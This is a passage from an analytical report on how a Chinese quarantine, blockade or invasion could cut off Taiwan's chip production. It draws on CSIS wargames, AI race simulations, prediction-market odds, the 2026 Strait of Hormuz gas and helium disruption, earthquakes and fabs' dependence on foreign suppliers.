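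American supply could begin to recover earlier, once the Arizona packaging plants opened. The 2.3 million accelerators a year estimated for 2029 would equal about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, a small fraction of what Taiwan supplies but more than six times China's estimated output in 2026. Unless China doubled its production every year, the American stock would be growing again well before China's could catch up.

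## Wargames and forecasts: how a conflict might unfold and how likely it is

How Taiwan's chip supply might be cut off depends on what China tries and how Taiwan and the United States respond. The most detailed public evidence comes from wargames, in which teams play the governments and a set of rules decides the results. *Lights Out?* (Cancian et al., 2025) reports 26 games of a Chinese blockade, run for CSIS. When nothing got through to Taiwan, chip production stopped in the ninth week for lack of electricity. American convoys usually kept the island supplied, but thousands of people often died. Wargames cannot show how likely a conflict is. Prices on one prediction market imply about a 10 percent chance of invasion each year, though they rest on little evidence.

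### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a quarantine, the China Coast Guard and other civilian agencies would stop and inspect selected ships, and Beijing would call this law enforcement on its own territory. At the study's launch, Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, suggested that China could cite breaches of Chinese law on making or exporting chips (transcript in CSIS, *Report Launch*, 2025). Inspectors could then hold back AI accelerators bound for the United States and let through chips that Chinese factories need. Finished chips leave by air, so China would have to turn back or divert cargo aircraft as well as ships.

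A blockade closes Taiwan to all traffic and relies on military force. The US Navy's legal handbook, which Cancian and colleagues cite, requires a blockade to apply to every country's ships, while a quarantine must be selective and proportionate. Because a blockade is an act of war between states, China would avoid the word, as President Kennedy did when he "quarantined" Cuba in 1962. Washington could object that a quarantine cannot legally keep out food or force Taiwan to give up its autonomy. But the United States does not recognise Taiwan as a state, and Cancian and colleagues consider Washington's legal position weak.

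| | Quarantine | Blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Coast guard, maritime safety ships, militia boats | Submarines, mines, missiles, warships, aircraft | Air and missile strikes, then a landing |
| Likely Chinese description | Customs or safety inspections | An internal security measure | Action against separatists |
| Chip exports | Continue unless China stops flights | Stop if airlines stop flying | Stop at once |
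| Supplies for the fabs | Fuel may arrive late or stay away | Gas runs out within two weeks, chemicals depend on flights | Power, staff and buildings all at risk |

A quarantine could cut off nearly as much trade as a blockade. The shipping experts whom Cancian and colleagues interviewed all expected commercial lines to obey Chinese notices. Most shipping contracts also end insurance cover in the affected area if any two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council go to war with each other. Taiwan might therefore have to bring in supplies on ships that its government or its partners controlled and insured.

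China could also interrupt Taiwan's fuel supplies without announcing it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington describes sabotage or cyberattacks on the terminals that receive liquefied natural gas (FDD, 2025). Few ships can carry this gas, so delaying even a handful could cause a long shortage.

### How a blockade would stop the fabs

The CSIS games begin in 2028, when China declares a zone around Taiwan and orders every ship entering it to stop first at a Chinese port. China can then board ships without firing, sink them with submarines and mines, attack them openly at sea, or fight a wider war that includes strikes on Taiwan and American bases. Taiwan can keep its forces in its own waters or attack Chinese ships farther out. The United States can stay out, fight only inside the zone, or also strike the Chinese mainland. Project staff played 21 games, each lasting 20 simulated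 weeks, at fixed levels of escalation. In five shorter games, outside players could escalate or negotiate as they chose.

For each simulated week, the staff worked out how many merchant ships Taiwan and its partners could find and crew, how many got past Chinese forces, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's economy. They added fuel deliveries to the island's stocks and subtracted the fuel it used. Once a fuel ran out, power stations could burn only what arrived that week. The games started with 12 days of natural gas, 45 days of coal and 146 days of oil, but Taiwan uses very little oil to make electricity.

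If no ships got through, gas ran out first, and electricity production fell to 73 percent of normal in week 3. Coal lasted until week 9, when production dropped to 24 percent. By week 21 the oil was gone, and production was 17 percent of normal. In the model, chip factories are protected until the shortage threatens people's health. When total electricity falls to 40 percent of normal, chip and electronics plants receive 56 percent of their normal supply. At 20 percent, they receive 8 percent, and nearly all their production stops. The fabs could therefore run for about two months and would stop almost as soon as the coal ran out.

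Defense News and others have quoted a fall to 20 percent of normal electricity as the study's main finding, but that figure comes from a passage about an airlift of food and other essentials. It is also low enough to stop chip production. Actual electricity output could be lower than the study estimates, because the model includes Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which closed in May 2025. Cancian and colleagues say that losing the plant cuts generating capacity by 6 percent. If output also fell by 6 percent of its normal level, electricity output in week 9 would be about 18 percent of normal instead of 24.

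Estimates differ on how much power the fabs would have after Taiwan ran out of natural gas but before it ran out of coal. Fox News reported a think-tank study in which an "energy quarantine" halves Taiwan's power within weeks and forces its leaders to choose between hospitals and chipmakers. Natural gas supplied 47 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, according to FDD, so losing it without a substitute would cut power by roughly half. Power falls less in the CSIS model, probably because in that model Taiwan diverts coal from other industries to power stations. Whether the fabs kept running normally would therefore depend on how quickly the government could ration fuel.

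Small changes in Taiwan's gas stocks would make little difference to chip production, because even doubling them would not keep the fabs running for long after the coal ran out. A *Taipei Times* commentary from May 2026 put the stocks at 10 to 11 days of supply early in the year, with a legal minimum of 14 days due in 2027.

In a more hopeful model by Chao, described by Domino Theory, Taiwan would have about a third of its normal electricity during a year-long blockade. Renewables would provide most of this, generating 70 terawatt-hours, or about 26 percent of annual use. They supplied only half that share in 2024. Chao also expects wartime demand to fall by 70 percent. Judging by its 2022 electricity use, TSMC would need nearly a quarter of the remaining supply to keep running.

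### Who could break the blockade

These seven of the fixed-level games show how the outcome changed as each side escalated.

| China's action | Response | Electricity in Taiwan | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards ships | Taiwan's forces stay in home waters | Below half of normal by week 9 | No deaths, but only 13 percent of ships get through |
| Boards ships | Taiwan's navy and air force attack the boarders | Lowest point 61 percent, normal by week 14 | Hundreds of Chinese coast guard and militia vessels |
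| Submarines and mines | Taiwan fights alone | One-third of demand by week 10 | 2,256 dead on Taiwan's side, 206 on China's |
| Submarines and mines | The United States fights inside the zone | Normal from week 7 | Few merchant ships, most of the Chinese submarines taking part |
| Open attacks at sea | The United States fights inside the zone | Normal by week 13 | 25 US warships, 206 US and 684 Chinese fighter aircraft |
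| Wider war, with attacks on Taiwan's grid | The United States fights inside the zone | Zero in week 5, then never above 10 percent | 33 surface warships, two US carriers, 153 merchant ships |
| Wider war, with attacks on Taiwan's grid | The United States also strikes the mainland | 13 percent in the worst week | 20,529 dead on the American and Taiwanese side, 13,515 on China's |

Taiwan could defeat the Chinese coast guard without help, but not the submarines. In one game the United States sent weapons and intelligence but no forces, as it has for Ukraine, and this aid hardly changed Taiwan's fuel supply. Taiwan's main shortage was of ships and aircraft to hunt submarines.

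At almost every level, the losing side had a strong reason to escalate. If Taiwan sank the boarding ships, China could give up or send submarines. If the submarines began to starve the island, the United States had to intervene or accept a settlement on Chinese terms. Once US forces were fighting only inside the zone, they could not attack the mainland airfields and missile launchers that China was using to sink their ships.

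Winning at sea did not always keep the fabs running. In the games where China bombed power stations, fuel reached Taiwan but the damaged grid could not use it. In the wider war with American forces confined to the zone, stronger equipment and faster repairs raised average electricity production from about 10 percent to about 75 percent of normal. The size of this gain is uncertain because the researchers simply assumed that each bomb would do half as much damage and repairs would go twice as fast.

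Preparation also helped at sea. When the researchers assumed that Taiwan could requisition most Taiwanese-owned ships and had contracts for extra gas tankers, far more cargo arrived in the early weeks. In a complete cut-off, an extra two weeks' fuel in reserve and a rationing plan delayed the worst shortages by about three weeks. That would give diplomats more time and let TSMC finish some of the wafers already in production.

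### When the players could choose

The five free-play games involved about 50 participants, including retired generals, former defence officials and specialists on Asia. None of the players came from China. The China team had to bring about unification with the least possible damage to its own forces and Taiwan's economy, while the other teams tried to preserve Taiwan's political status.

Two games ended in full-scale war. In the first, China opened with strikes that destroyed much of Taiwan's navy and air force, and later attacked Guam and Japan after American missiles hit its airfields. The second began with a skirmish around a convoy and escalated to the same level of violence through a series of responses. In the third, the United States refused to escort convoys and instead stopped Chinese ships at distant straits such as Malacca. Far fewer people died, but Taiwan received much less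 fuel.

The other two games led to negotiations. In the fourth, China offered to lift the blockade if Taiwan's president resigned and American forces left the island, and play ended before the teams agreed. In the fifth, China and Japan agreed to escort merchant ships to Taiwan together. That arrangement could have kept the fabs running, but it would have given Beijing a say in which ships reached Taiwan and might have been the first step toward a coerced settlement. When Taiwanese citizens played the Taiwan team, they refused to discuss any concessions.

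Most teams tried not to escalate. They made small moves as signals, but the other side often misread them and responded with larger ones. The fifth game ended with about 500 deaths, the fewest of the five. The study reports 20,634 coalition casualties for the first game in one passage and 13,000 total casualties in another, so its casualty figures are only a rough guide.

The gas shortage is the more reliable finding, since it appeared in all the scenarios and follows directly from Taiwan's small stocks. The games also show which decisions would matter most, such as whether Japan opened its ports to convoys. They cannot show how long Taiwan would hold out, because the researchers assumed it would resist and set no level of hardship at which either side gave up. The researchers also excluded nuclear weapons.

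The games also do not measure the probability of war, because the researchers began with a Chinese decision to impose a blockade and chose which combinations to test. Two full-scale wars in five games therefore do not imply a 40 percent chance that a real blockade would end that way. Swift thought analysts already spent too much time trying to estimate how likely such events were.

### The earlier invasion games

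*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 CSIS wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In most of them, American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the landing and Taiwan stayed autonomous. But the allies lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and the war left Taiwan's economy in ruins. Even a successful defence might therefore not save the chip supply.

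Classified games at the Pentagon have reportedly gone worse for the United States than the CSIS games. An interviewee in The China Project's *Wargaming a Taiwan invasion scenario* thought the CSIS report dismissed the classified games too readily. Outsiders cannot check whether better intelligence or harsher assumptions explain the difference.

According to the blockade study, China is unlikely to use a blockade to prepare for an invasion. A blockade would warn other countries, and China could lose ships it needed for the landing. If China invaded without one, the fabs would not have a two-month grace period.

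### Compute as a motive in *Intelligence Rising*

The CSIS games take China's motive as given, whereas in the *Intelligence Rising* games it can arise from competition over AI. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent, all trying to develop AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

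In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the main factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and seized TSMC's fabs. Western companies then fell well behind, and in some games China restarted the fabs for its own use. Still, the organisers found that losing Taiwan's chips slowed AI development but did not stop it, and that Taiwan rarely decided the outcome. They do not say how many games they count as most recent.

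The players were mostly people interested in AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone working in or training for AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about the dangers of AI. Most of the in-person games were in Britain, and none were in China or Taiwan.

In each turn, a team chose two actions of any kind and divided its research effort among AI projects. A facilitator then decided what happened, using scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power and often a roll of the dice. The three facilitators, who had helped design the game and also wrote the paper, acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Their written records cover only 17 of the 43 games, and for the rest they relied largely on memory.

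The rules gave China several reasons to seize the fabs. More compute meant faster AI research, and a team that fell behind could use military force to slow the leader, although stealing research secrets by hacking was also a very common way to catch up. Taiwan had no team to resist or bargain. Military power was useful mainly for winning, and the players did not have to suffer a ruined economy or the deaths of their own citizens. The facilitator also partly decided whether China could operate the fabs, which in reality would depend on foreign suppliers. The games show that people who believe AI will decide the balance of power can easily persuade themselves to start a war over chips, but they are weak evidence that Chinese leaders would do so.

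### How likely is a war?

American officials have said more in public about China's military readiness than about its intentions. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the region, told Congress that the threat of an invasion could become real within six years. In February 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said Xi had told China's armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027 but had not necessarily decided to invade then or in any other year. General Mark Milley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 2023, likewise interpreted 2027 as a goal for capability.

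Specialists disagree about what would lead China to attack once its military is ready. Lonnie Henley, a former US defence intelligence officer, expects China to attack only if it concludes that peaceful unification has become impossible. On this view, the risk depends heavily on politics in Taipei and Washington. President Trump said in February 2025 that he never comments on whether he would defend Taiwan.

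Surveys ask several different questions about the risk:

- In a 2024 CSIS survey, 64 percent of 52 American specialists and 89 percent of 35 Taiwanese ones thought a blockade likely if China sought unification by force within five years. They were not estimating the chance that China would use force at all.
- In an Atlantic Council survey, 65 percent of the experts expected a conflict over Taiwan within ten years. This is the share of experts who expected one, which is different from a 65 percent probability.

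*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, quotes odds from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, of about 22 percent for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent for one before 2030. The essay is undated, but it gives Xi's age as 72, so it was probably written between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Its author thinks the 22 percent is somewhat high and has bet against it, but does not believe these markets count a blockade, and notes that others gave higher odds for a more limited conflict.

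The two Manifold figures imply a fairly steady risk. If there is a 78 percent chance of no invasion by the end of 2027 and a 63 percent chance of none by the end of 2029, the yearly risk in 2028 and 2029 is

1 − √(0.63 / 0.78) ≈ 10 percent

The chance of an invasion before 2028 works out to between 9 and 15 percent a year, depending on when the essay was written, so the bettors did not expect a sharp peak in 2027. China had not invaded by early December 2026, so part of the period covered by the 22 percent has passed. At 10 percent a year, the chance of an invasion in the remaining 13 months would be about 11 percent.

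Even this number deserves little confidence. Play money gives bettors only a weak reason to be careful, and a prize for correctly predicting a great-power war may matter little to the winner once the war has begun. There are also no close precedents for estimating how often such a war happens.

### Would a war come before transformative AI?

Many AI forecasts treat a war over Taiwan as a result of the AI race. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, China considers an invasion or blockade only because the United States has more compute. In another scenario, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects.

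The essay argues that a war could easily start earlier and for other reasons, none of which require anyone in Beijing to believe in transformative AI. Xi may want to secure his legacy, and slower growth and an ageing population could persuade Chinese leaders that their chances will get worse. China is building special barges for landing troops and vehicles, although Cancian and colleagues point out that it is not buying the large numbers of cheap landing craft that would suggest an imminent invasion.

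How much this matters depends on how far away such AI is. If the yearly chance of a war unrelated to AI is w and transformative AI arrives in T years, the chance that the war comes first is

P = 1 − (1 − w)^T

The table uses the market's 10 percent and, for comparison, a more sceptical 3 percent.

| Years until transformative AI | War first, at 3 percent a year | War first, at 10 percent a year |
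|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 percent | 19 percent |
| 5 | 14 percent | 41 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent | 65 percent |

The market figure includes any invasion that AI might cause, so the right-hand column is probably too high for wars unrelated to AI. The market figure also excludes blockades, which would add to the risk. The essay's case was strongest when several *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their median dates for superintelligence into the 2030s. AI has advanced quickly since then, and if superintelligence arrives sooner, there is less time for an unrelated war to start first. Even a 6 percent chance is large enough to mention in a forecast of AI progress.

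The order of events would also affect what governments did with the fabs. If Washington and Beijing already believed that AI would decide the balance of power, each might rather destroy the fabs than let the other have them. If they did not, the essay suggests, Washington might treat chips as an ordinary bargaining tool and loosen export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, to end a blockade. Leaders could also realize during a war that had started for other reasons that they saw AI as decisive, and fabs and data centers might then become targets.

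## Real disruptions: what earthquakes, fuel shocks and military exercises have shown

Real events can test some of the assumptions behind wargames and economic models. The largest disruption began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Taiwan lost the source of a third of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) and most of its helium, yet TSMC reported record profits that autumn. Earthquakes in April 2024 and January 2025 each cost the company no more than about half a day's revenue, and Chinese military exercises have delayed flights but had no visible effect on chip exports. In all these cases, Taiwan could still buy what it lacked and ships could still deliver it, but a blockade would prevent both.

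### Nine months of disruption in the Gulf

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz on March 4 and attacked energy plants around the Gulf. One of them was Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest LNG export site, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan and South Korea Safeguard Semiconductor Supply Chains Amid US-Iranian Tensions* (2026). No LNG carrier crossed the strait in March, and S&P Global's *Limited uptick in Hormuz LNG traffic offers scant relief to global markets* (2026) put the loss at about 20 percent of world supply.

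Traffic seemed about to recover in June, when Iran lifted its blockade under an interim deal with Washington. Taiwan's state oil company, CPC, hoped to receive Qatari cargoes from early September (Liu, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*, 2026). But within days Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the strait shut again (MarineLink, *Qatar LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps*, 2026). Ship-tracking data showed no Qatar-linked LNG carriers crossing in August and only a few in September, though *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (MarineLink, 2026) notes that some may have crossed with their transponders off. On December 2, *Iran War to Create Lasting Risk Premium for LNG Flow, Vitol Says* (gCaptain, 2026) reported that gas in Asia and Europe still cost more than twice as much as before the war.

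Few places looked more exposed to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz than Taiwan. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), written for the French Institute of International Relations, reports that Taiwan made 48 percent of its electricity from LNG in 2025 and bought 34 percent of that LNG from Qatar, so Qatari gas supplied about 16 percent of its power. Taiwan's LNG stocks covered only 12 days. By mid-March, Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026) had relayed a warning that the island would struggle to meet its needs, and a Tom's Hardware headline had said the closure was only days away from crippling Taiwan's chip industry.

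### Epoch AI's prediction

On April 10, five weeks into the closure, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted that many more months of it would probably not interrupt AI chip production. It argued that chipmakers earn so much from each unit of energy that they could outbid almost anyone else for it.

TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8 percent of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price of NT$3.81 per kilowatt-hour, that cost about $3 billion, which Epoch AI put at under 3 percent of TSMC's revenue. TSMC's revenue that year was about NT$2.9 trillion ($90 billion), so the true share was slightly over 3 percent, but the argument works just as well with that number. If nothing else changes, the rise in power prices that would wipe out a chipmaker's operating profit is

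k = 1 + m / e

Here k is the new price as a multiple of the old one, m is operating profit as a share of revenue, and e is electricity's share of revenue. With m at 50 percent and e at 3.3 percent, k is about 16. Gas prices in Asia and Europe had risen by about 70 percent when Epoch AI made its prediction. TSMC could also pass higher costs on to Nvidia, which has a gross margin of 70 to 75 percent.

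Epoch AI was less confident about helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and to create an inert atmosphere. The Gulf produces about a third of the world's supply. By one estimate chipmakers use 24 percent of all helium, and Epoch AI expected them to outbid other users, such as laboratories and operators of medical scanners. It also acknowledged that a severe enough fuel shortage could force Taiwan to ration electricity, but thought the government would cut off other businesses before the fabs.

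### How Taiwan replaced the gas

Far less gas disappeared from the market than the 20 percent figure suggests. From March to June, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates loaded 35 billion cubic metres less LNG than a year earlier, but production elsewhere rose by 27 billion. The IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) puts the fall in world production at only 4 percent. Asian prices rose above European ones, which gave sellers a reason to send spare cargoes to Asia. Chinese companies imported 12 percent less LNG than a year before, leaving more for other buyers.

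CPC, Taiwan's only LNG importer, bought heavily on the spot market, where sellers offer single cargoes at the day's price. It also obtained cargoes from the United States and Australia, some of them originally meant for Japan and South Korea. Simorre writes that Taiwan reportedly arranged this with the two countries, which wanted chip production to continue. By early April the government had secured enough gas for that month and May. It also asked a coal-fired power station at Mailiao to generate more electricity temporarily.

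Unlike other Asian governments, Taiwan's government did not ask people to use less energy, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*. In South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix had to take emergency steps to save electricity. At the end of July, after the fighting had spread to the Red Sea, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) still described Taiwan's domestic supply as stable.

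The replacement gas was expensive. In April Taiwan's economics ministry expected CPC to spend an extra $6.5 billion on gas and oil by the summer. Taipower, the state power company, had to pay 42 percent more for gas that month and expected the increase to cost it up to $2.9 billion over the rest of the year. The government held down electricity prices, with local elections due in November. It later proposed a supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion ($19.8 billion), nearly 70 percent of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. In September CPC was still freezing gas prices for households and industry, but it raised them by another 5.83 percent for power companies (Focus Taiwan's *Natural gas prices to consumers, industry to remain unchanged* (2026)).

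TSMC had little need to outbid other buyers for energy, because the state outbid them first and passed most of the cost to taxpayers. TSMC could have paid its own share. If Taipower had raised the company's whole electricity bill by 42 percent, the increase would have equaled about 1.4 percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue.

Poorer countries had no such cushion. The Straits Times' *A $9.4 billion fuel bill sees developing Asian nations sour on LNG* (2026) reported in September that costs had more than doubled for developing Asian countries that had lost their Qatari contracts. The consultancy Rystad expected importers worldwide to spend $39 billion more on LNG in 2026 while buying less, according to LNG Industry's *Rystad Energy* (2026). Outbidding secures LNG only if other buyers give way.

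### The helium shortage

The Global Taiwan Institute calls Taiwan's helium supply diversified, but Simorre's more convincing customs data show that 86 percent of its helium imports came from Qatar in 2025. The institute also says that the attacks removed 14 percent of world supply, whereas Simorre puts the loss at 14 percent of Qatar's exports. The closure blocked much more helium than either figure implies, because undamaged plants could not ship theirs either.

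Fabs keep little helium on site and rely on regular deliveries, because liquid helium has to stay extremely cold and slowly boils away. Ships that had left the Gulf before the war kept fabs in Taiwan and South Korea supplied until early April. Even so, Taiwan's chip industry association said its members had begun to face shortages by the third week of the war, TVBS reported. The association's chairman was also a senior vice president of TSMC, which was telling investors that it expected no significant impact.

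Both statements were probably true, because TSMC recycles most of its helium. Simorre gives recovery rates of up to 80 to 90 percent for the company, while the Global Taiwan Institute gives 60 to 75 percent for Taiwanese chipmakers in general. A fab that recovers 90 percent of its helium has to buy 10 units for every 100 it uses, compared with 40 at 60 percent recovery and 100 without recycling. Some smaller companies that make older kinds of chips had no recycling equipment, and they faced late deliveries and shrinking profits as the price of helium nearly doubled in some cases.

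Suppliers found replacements in North America, and the French company Air Liquide planned to draw on its underground stores in Europe. On April 16 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company had several suppliers and a safety stock. Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in ‘near term’* (2026) quotes him as expecting no near-term effect on operations. A Bloomberg Economics analyst in the Daily Herald thought a long shortage could lead chipmakers to favour AI chips over less profitable ones. Such a shortage would hurt carmakers and electronics companies before it hurt AI developers.

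### Was the prediction right?

TSMC's results support Epoch AI's account. TSMC (2026) announced April revenue of NT$410.7 billion, up 17.5 percent from a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue rose 41 percent to $46.7 billion, and Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reported a forecast of at least $52.3 billion for the fourth quarter. Between April and October, the company raised its forecast for full-year revenue growth from slightly more than 30 percent to 44 percent.

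Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, since TSMC also earns more when it raises prices or sells a larger share of advanced chips. A small loss of production might not show in these numbers, but a serious one would have forced TSMC to cut its forecasts, because customers wanted more chips than it could make.

Costs did rise. In April, Tom's Hardware reported TSMC's warning that certain chemicals and gases would probably cost more. But when the gross margin fell in the third quarter, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed the drop to the new 2 nm process. The operating margin was still 58.7 percent, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026), so TSMC had even more room to absorb higher costs than Epoch AI had assumed.

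The prediction was therefore right about AI chips, and the test was fair because the disruption lasted far longer than the five weeks that had passed when Epoch AI made it. The explanation was incomplete, however. Epoch AI had expected profits to protect chip production, but much of the protection came from subsidies, coal and friendly governments. Prices never came close to the sixteenfold rise that would have made the fabs unprofitable. At the end of September, *Gas Outlook Monthly* (Gas Outlook, 2026) called the LNG market "tight, but non-catastrophic".

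### Earthquakes and drought

Taiwan lies where two tectonic plates meet, and TSMC builds its fabs to withstand frequent earthquakes. The earthquake on April 3, 2024, was the island's strongest in 25 years, with a magnitude of 7.2 on Taiwan's scale. Its centre was near Hualien on the east coast, so the shaking was much weaker at the fabs in the west. The machines stopped and staff evacuated some of the buildings. TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. The power stayed on, and the EUV machines were undamaged. TSMC scrapped an undisclosed number of unfinished wafers and estimated its loss after insurance at NT$3 billion (about $92 million).

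A weaker earthquake, of magnitude 6.4, cost TSMC more on January 21, 2025 because it struck near the fabs in Tainan. The company lost about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance. Press estimates of the number of wafers scrapped ranged from about 10,000 to more than 30,000. TSMC could process about 17 million wafers a year, so 30,000 wafers would be about 15 hours of production. The company kept its revenue forecast for the quarter but expected to finish near the lower end.

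The best recent example of a long power loss at a fab is from February 2021, when the local utility cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, during a winter storm. Samsung needed about six weeks to return to normal production and lost around 71,000 wafers, worth roughly $300 million. It had some warning, and its suppliers could reach the site once the roads were clear. Taiwan's fabs would probably need longer after an island-wide outage, because they use finer processes and would all be restarting at once.

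Taiwan's government has put the fabs' water supply ahead of farmers' before. No typhoon struck the island in 2020, and the drought that followed was its worst in more than half a century. In 2021 officials stopped irrigation on about 74,000 hectares of farmland and told factories in the driest areas to cut their water use by more than a tenth. TSMC trucked in water and reported no effect on production. The rain returned in June, before the government had to choose between supplying households and supplying fabs.

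### Chinese exercises around Taiwan

China has held several large military exercises around Taiwan since August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. These four show how the exercises have changed.

| Exercise | What China did | Effect on transport |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, about a week | Fired 11 missiles into nearby waters and closed six areas to traffic | Airlines cancelled or rerouted flights, and ships sailed around the closed areas |
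| October 2024, one day | Flew a record 153 military aircraft near Taiwan and rehearsed blocking its ports | Ports and airports kept working |
| April 2025, two days | Rehearsed ship inspections and strikes on ports and energy plants | Ports and airports kept working |
| December 2025, two days | Fired rockets closer to the island and rehearsed a blockade of its main ports | More than 100,000 international air passengers faced delays or changes, and airlines cancelled dozens of domestic flights |

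Chip exports show no sign of disruption from these events. TSMC's monthly revenue set records in both August 2022 and October 2024, though this is weak evidence because a delay of a few days would hardly appear in a monthly total. The London insurers' committee that lists dangerous waters did not add Taiwan's after the 2022 exercise, so shipowners did not pay the extra premiums that follow a listing. But some insurers reportedly charged more to cover investments in Taiwan against political risk, or stopped offering such cover.

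All four exercises were shorter than the 12 days that Taiwan's gas stocks last, so ships that waited for an exercise to finish still arrived in time. The air route that finished chips depend on has been tested even less. In April 2023 China planned to close an area north of Taiwan to aircraft for three days because of a rocket launch, then cut the closure to 27 minutes after Taipei objected.

The exercises have given Chinese forces practice and shown other governments what a blockade might look like. Hormuz is a better guide to how shipowners would behave if China kept its forces in place and began to turn ships away, because the exercises do not show this.

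### What a blockade would change

Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz without physically sealing it. The day after the Revolutionary Guards declared the strait shut in June, MarineLink's data showed five ships passing through, down from 26 the day before. Some ships may have switched off their transponders, but LNG carrier owners had already kept almost all their ships away for months for fear of attack. China has a much larger navy than Iran, and Taiwan has no pipeline to fall back on. The episode supports the assumption in the CSIS blockade games that most commercial ships would stay away if China told them to.

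In a blockade, spending more would no longer solve a fuel shortage, because any cargo CPC bought in Texas or Australia would still have to reach a terminal in Taiwan. One of the government's main responses to the 2026 crisis would therefore do little against a Chinese blockade. In October CPC agreed to invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan LNG project and to buy 6 million tonnes a year from it, according to Enerdata's *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project* (2026). Those shipments would avoid the Middle East but arrive at the same few Taiwanese terminals.

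Storage and nuclear power would help in both kinds of crisis, since a reactor can run for more than a year on one load of fuel. But CSIS expects no reactor to restart before 2028 and thinks the two plants under review would supply at most 10 percent of demand in 2030. By then TSMC may use about 15 percent of Taiwan's electricity, up from 9 percent now. A Taiwanese public think tank estimates that the island could manage for just over 40 days without imports if it used all its stocks and its renewable power.

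In July Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, warned that interrupting Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry replied that the chip supply chain was resilient (Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026)). The ministry had good evidence that Taiwan could cope with expensive fuel, but not that it could cope if fuel ran out.

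| Part of the system | What real events have tested | What nothing has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Losing the largest supplier | Losing every delivery at once |
| Helium and chemicals | High prices and late deliveries | Weeks without ships or cargo aircraft |
| Buildings and machines | Strong earthquakes, with repair crews and parts available | Bomb damage, with foreign engineers and parts shut out |
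| Electricity | Short interruptions | Weeks of rationing, then restarting many fabs together |
| Water | A severe drought | A drought or damaged pumps during a power shortage |
| Chip exports | Flight delays of a day or two | Closed airspace |

A blockade would also cause these failures at the same time. TSMC had full power after the 2024 earthquake and undamaged machines during the 2026 fuel crisis. In a blockade, its engineers might have to restart machines on an unreliable power supply while spare parts sat in warehouses in Japan or the Netherlands.

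At the height of the Hormuz crisis, Beijing said unification would solve Taiwan's shortages of electricity, gas and oil. Taipei could ignore the offer because it could still buy gas elsewhere. In a blockade, Beijing could make the same offer while causing the shortage itself, and a coerced settlement might be the quickest way to restart the fabs.

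## Supplier dependence: could China run captured fabs?

China could probably run captured leading-edge fabs for some months, but not for years unless their foreign suppliers agreed to stay. Fabs for older chips might last much longer. Whether the suppliers stayed would depend on how China gained control. After an invasion, the American, Dutch and Japanese governments would probably order their companies to leave. After a coerced settlement, the fabs would still be making chips for Apple and Nvidia, and the same governments might prefer to keep them supplied.

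### What a fab needs to keep working

The times in this table are rough estimates. They assume that China captured the buildings undamaged and that every supplier in the United States and allied countries stopped deliveries and service on the same day.

| What the fab needs | Who provides it | When a shortage would bite |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water | Taiwan's utilities | Within hours |
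| Engineers and technicians | TSMC | Within days |
| Process records and machine settings | TSMC | At once if lost, otherwise as they go out of date |
| High-bandwidth memory, for AI accelerators | Mostly South Korean companies | Within weeks |
| Photoresists and other special chemicals | Mostly Japanese companies | One to three months |
| EUV parts, servicing and software updates | ASML | Weeks for the first machines, within a year for most |
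| Parts and servicing for other machines | American and Japanese companies | Three months to more than a year |
| Customers' designs | Nvidia, Apple, AMD and others | No new designs, but existing ones stay usable for a year or more |
| Design software | American and German companies | A year or more, since only new designs need it |

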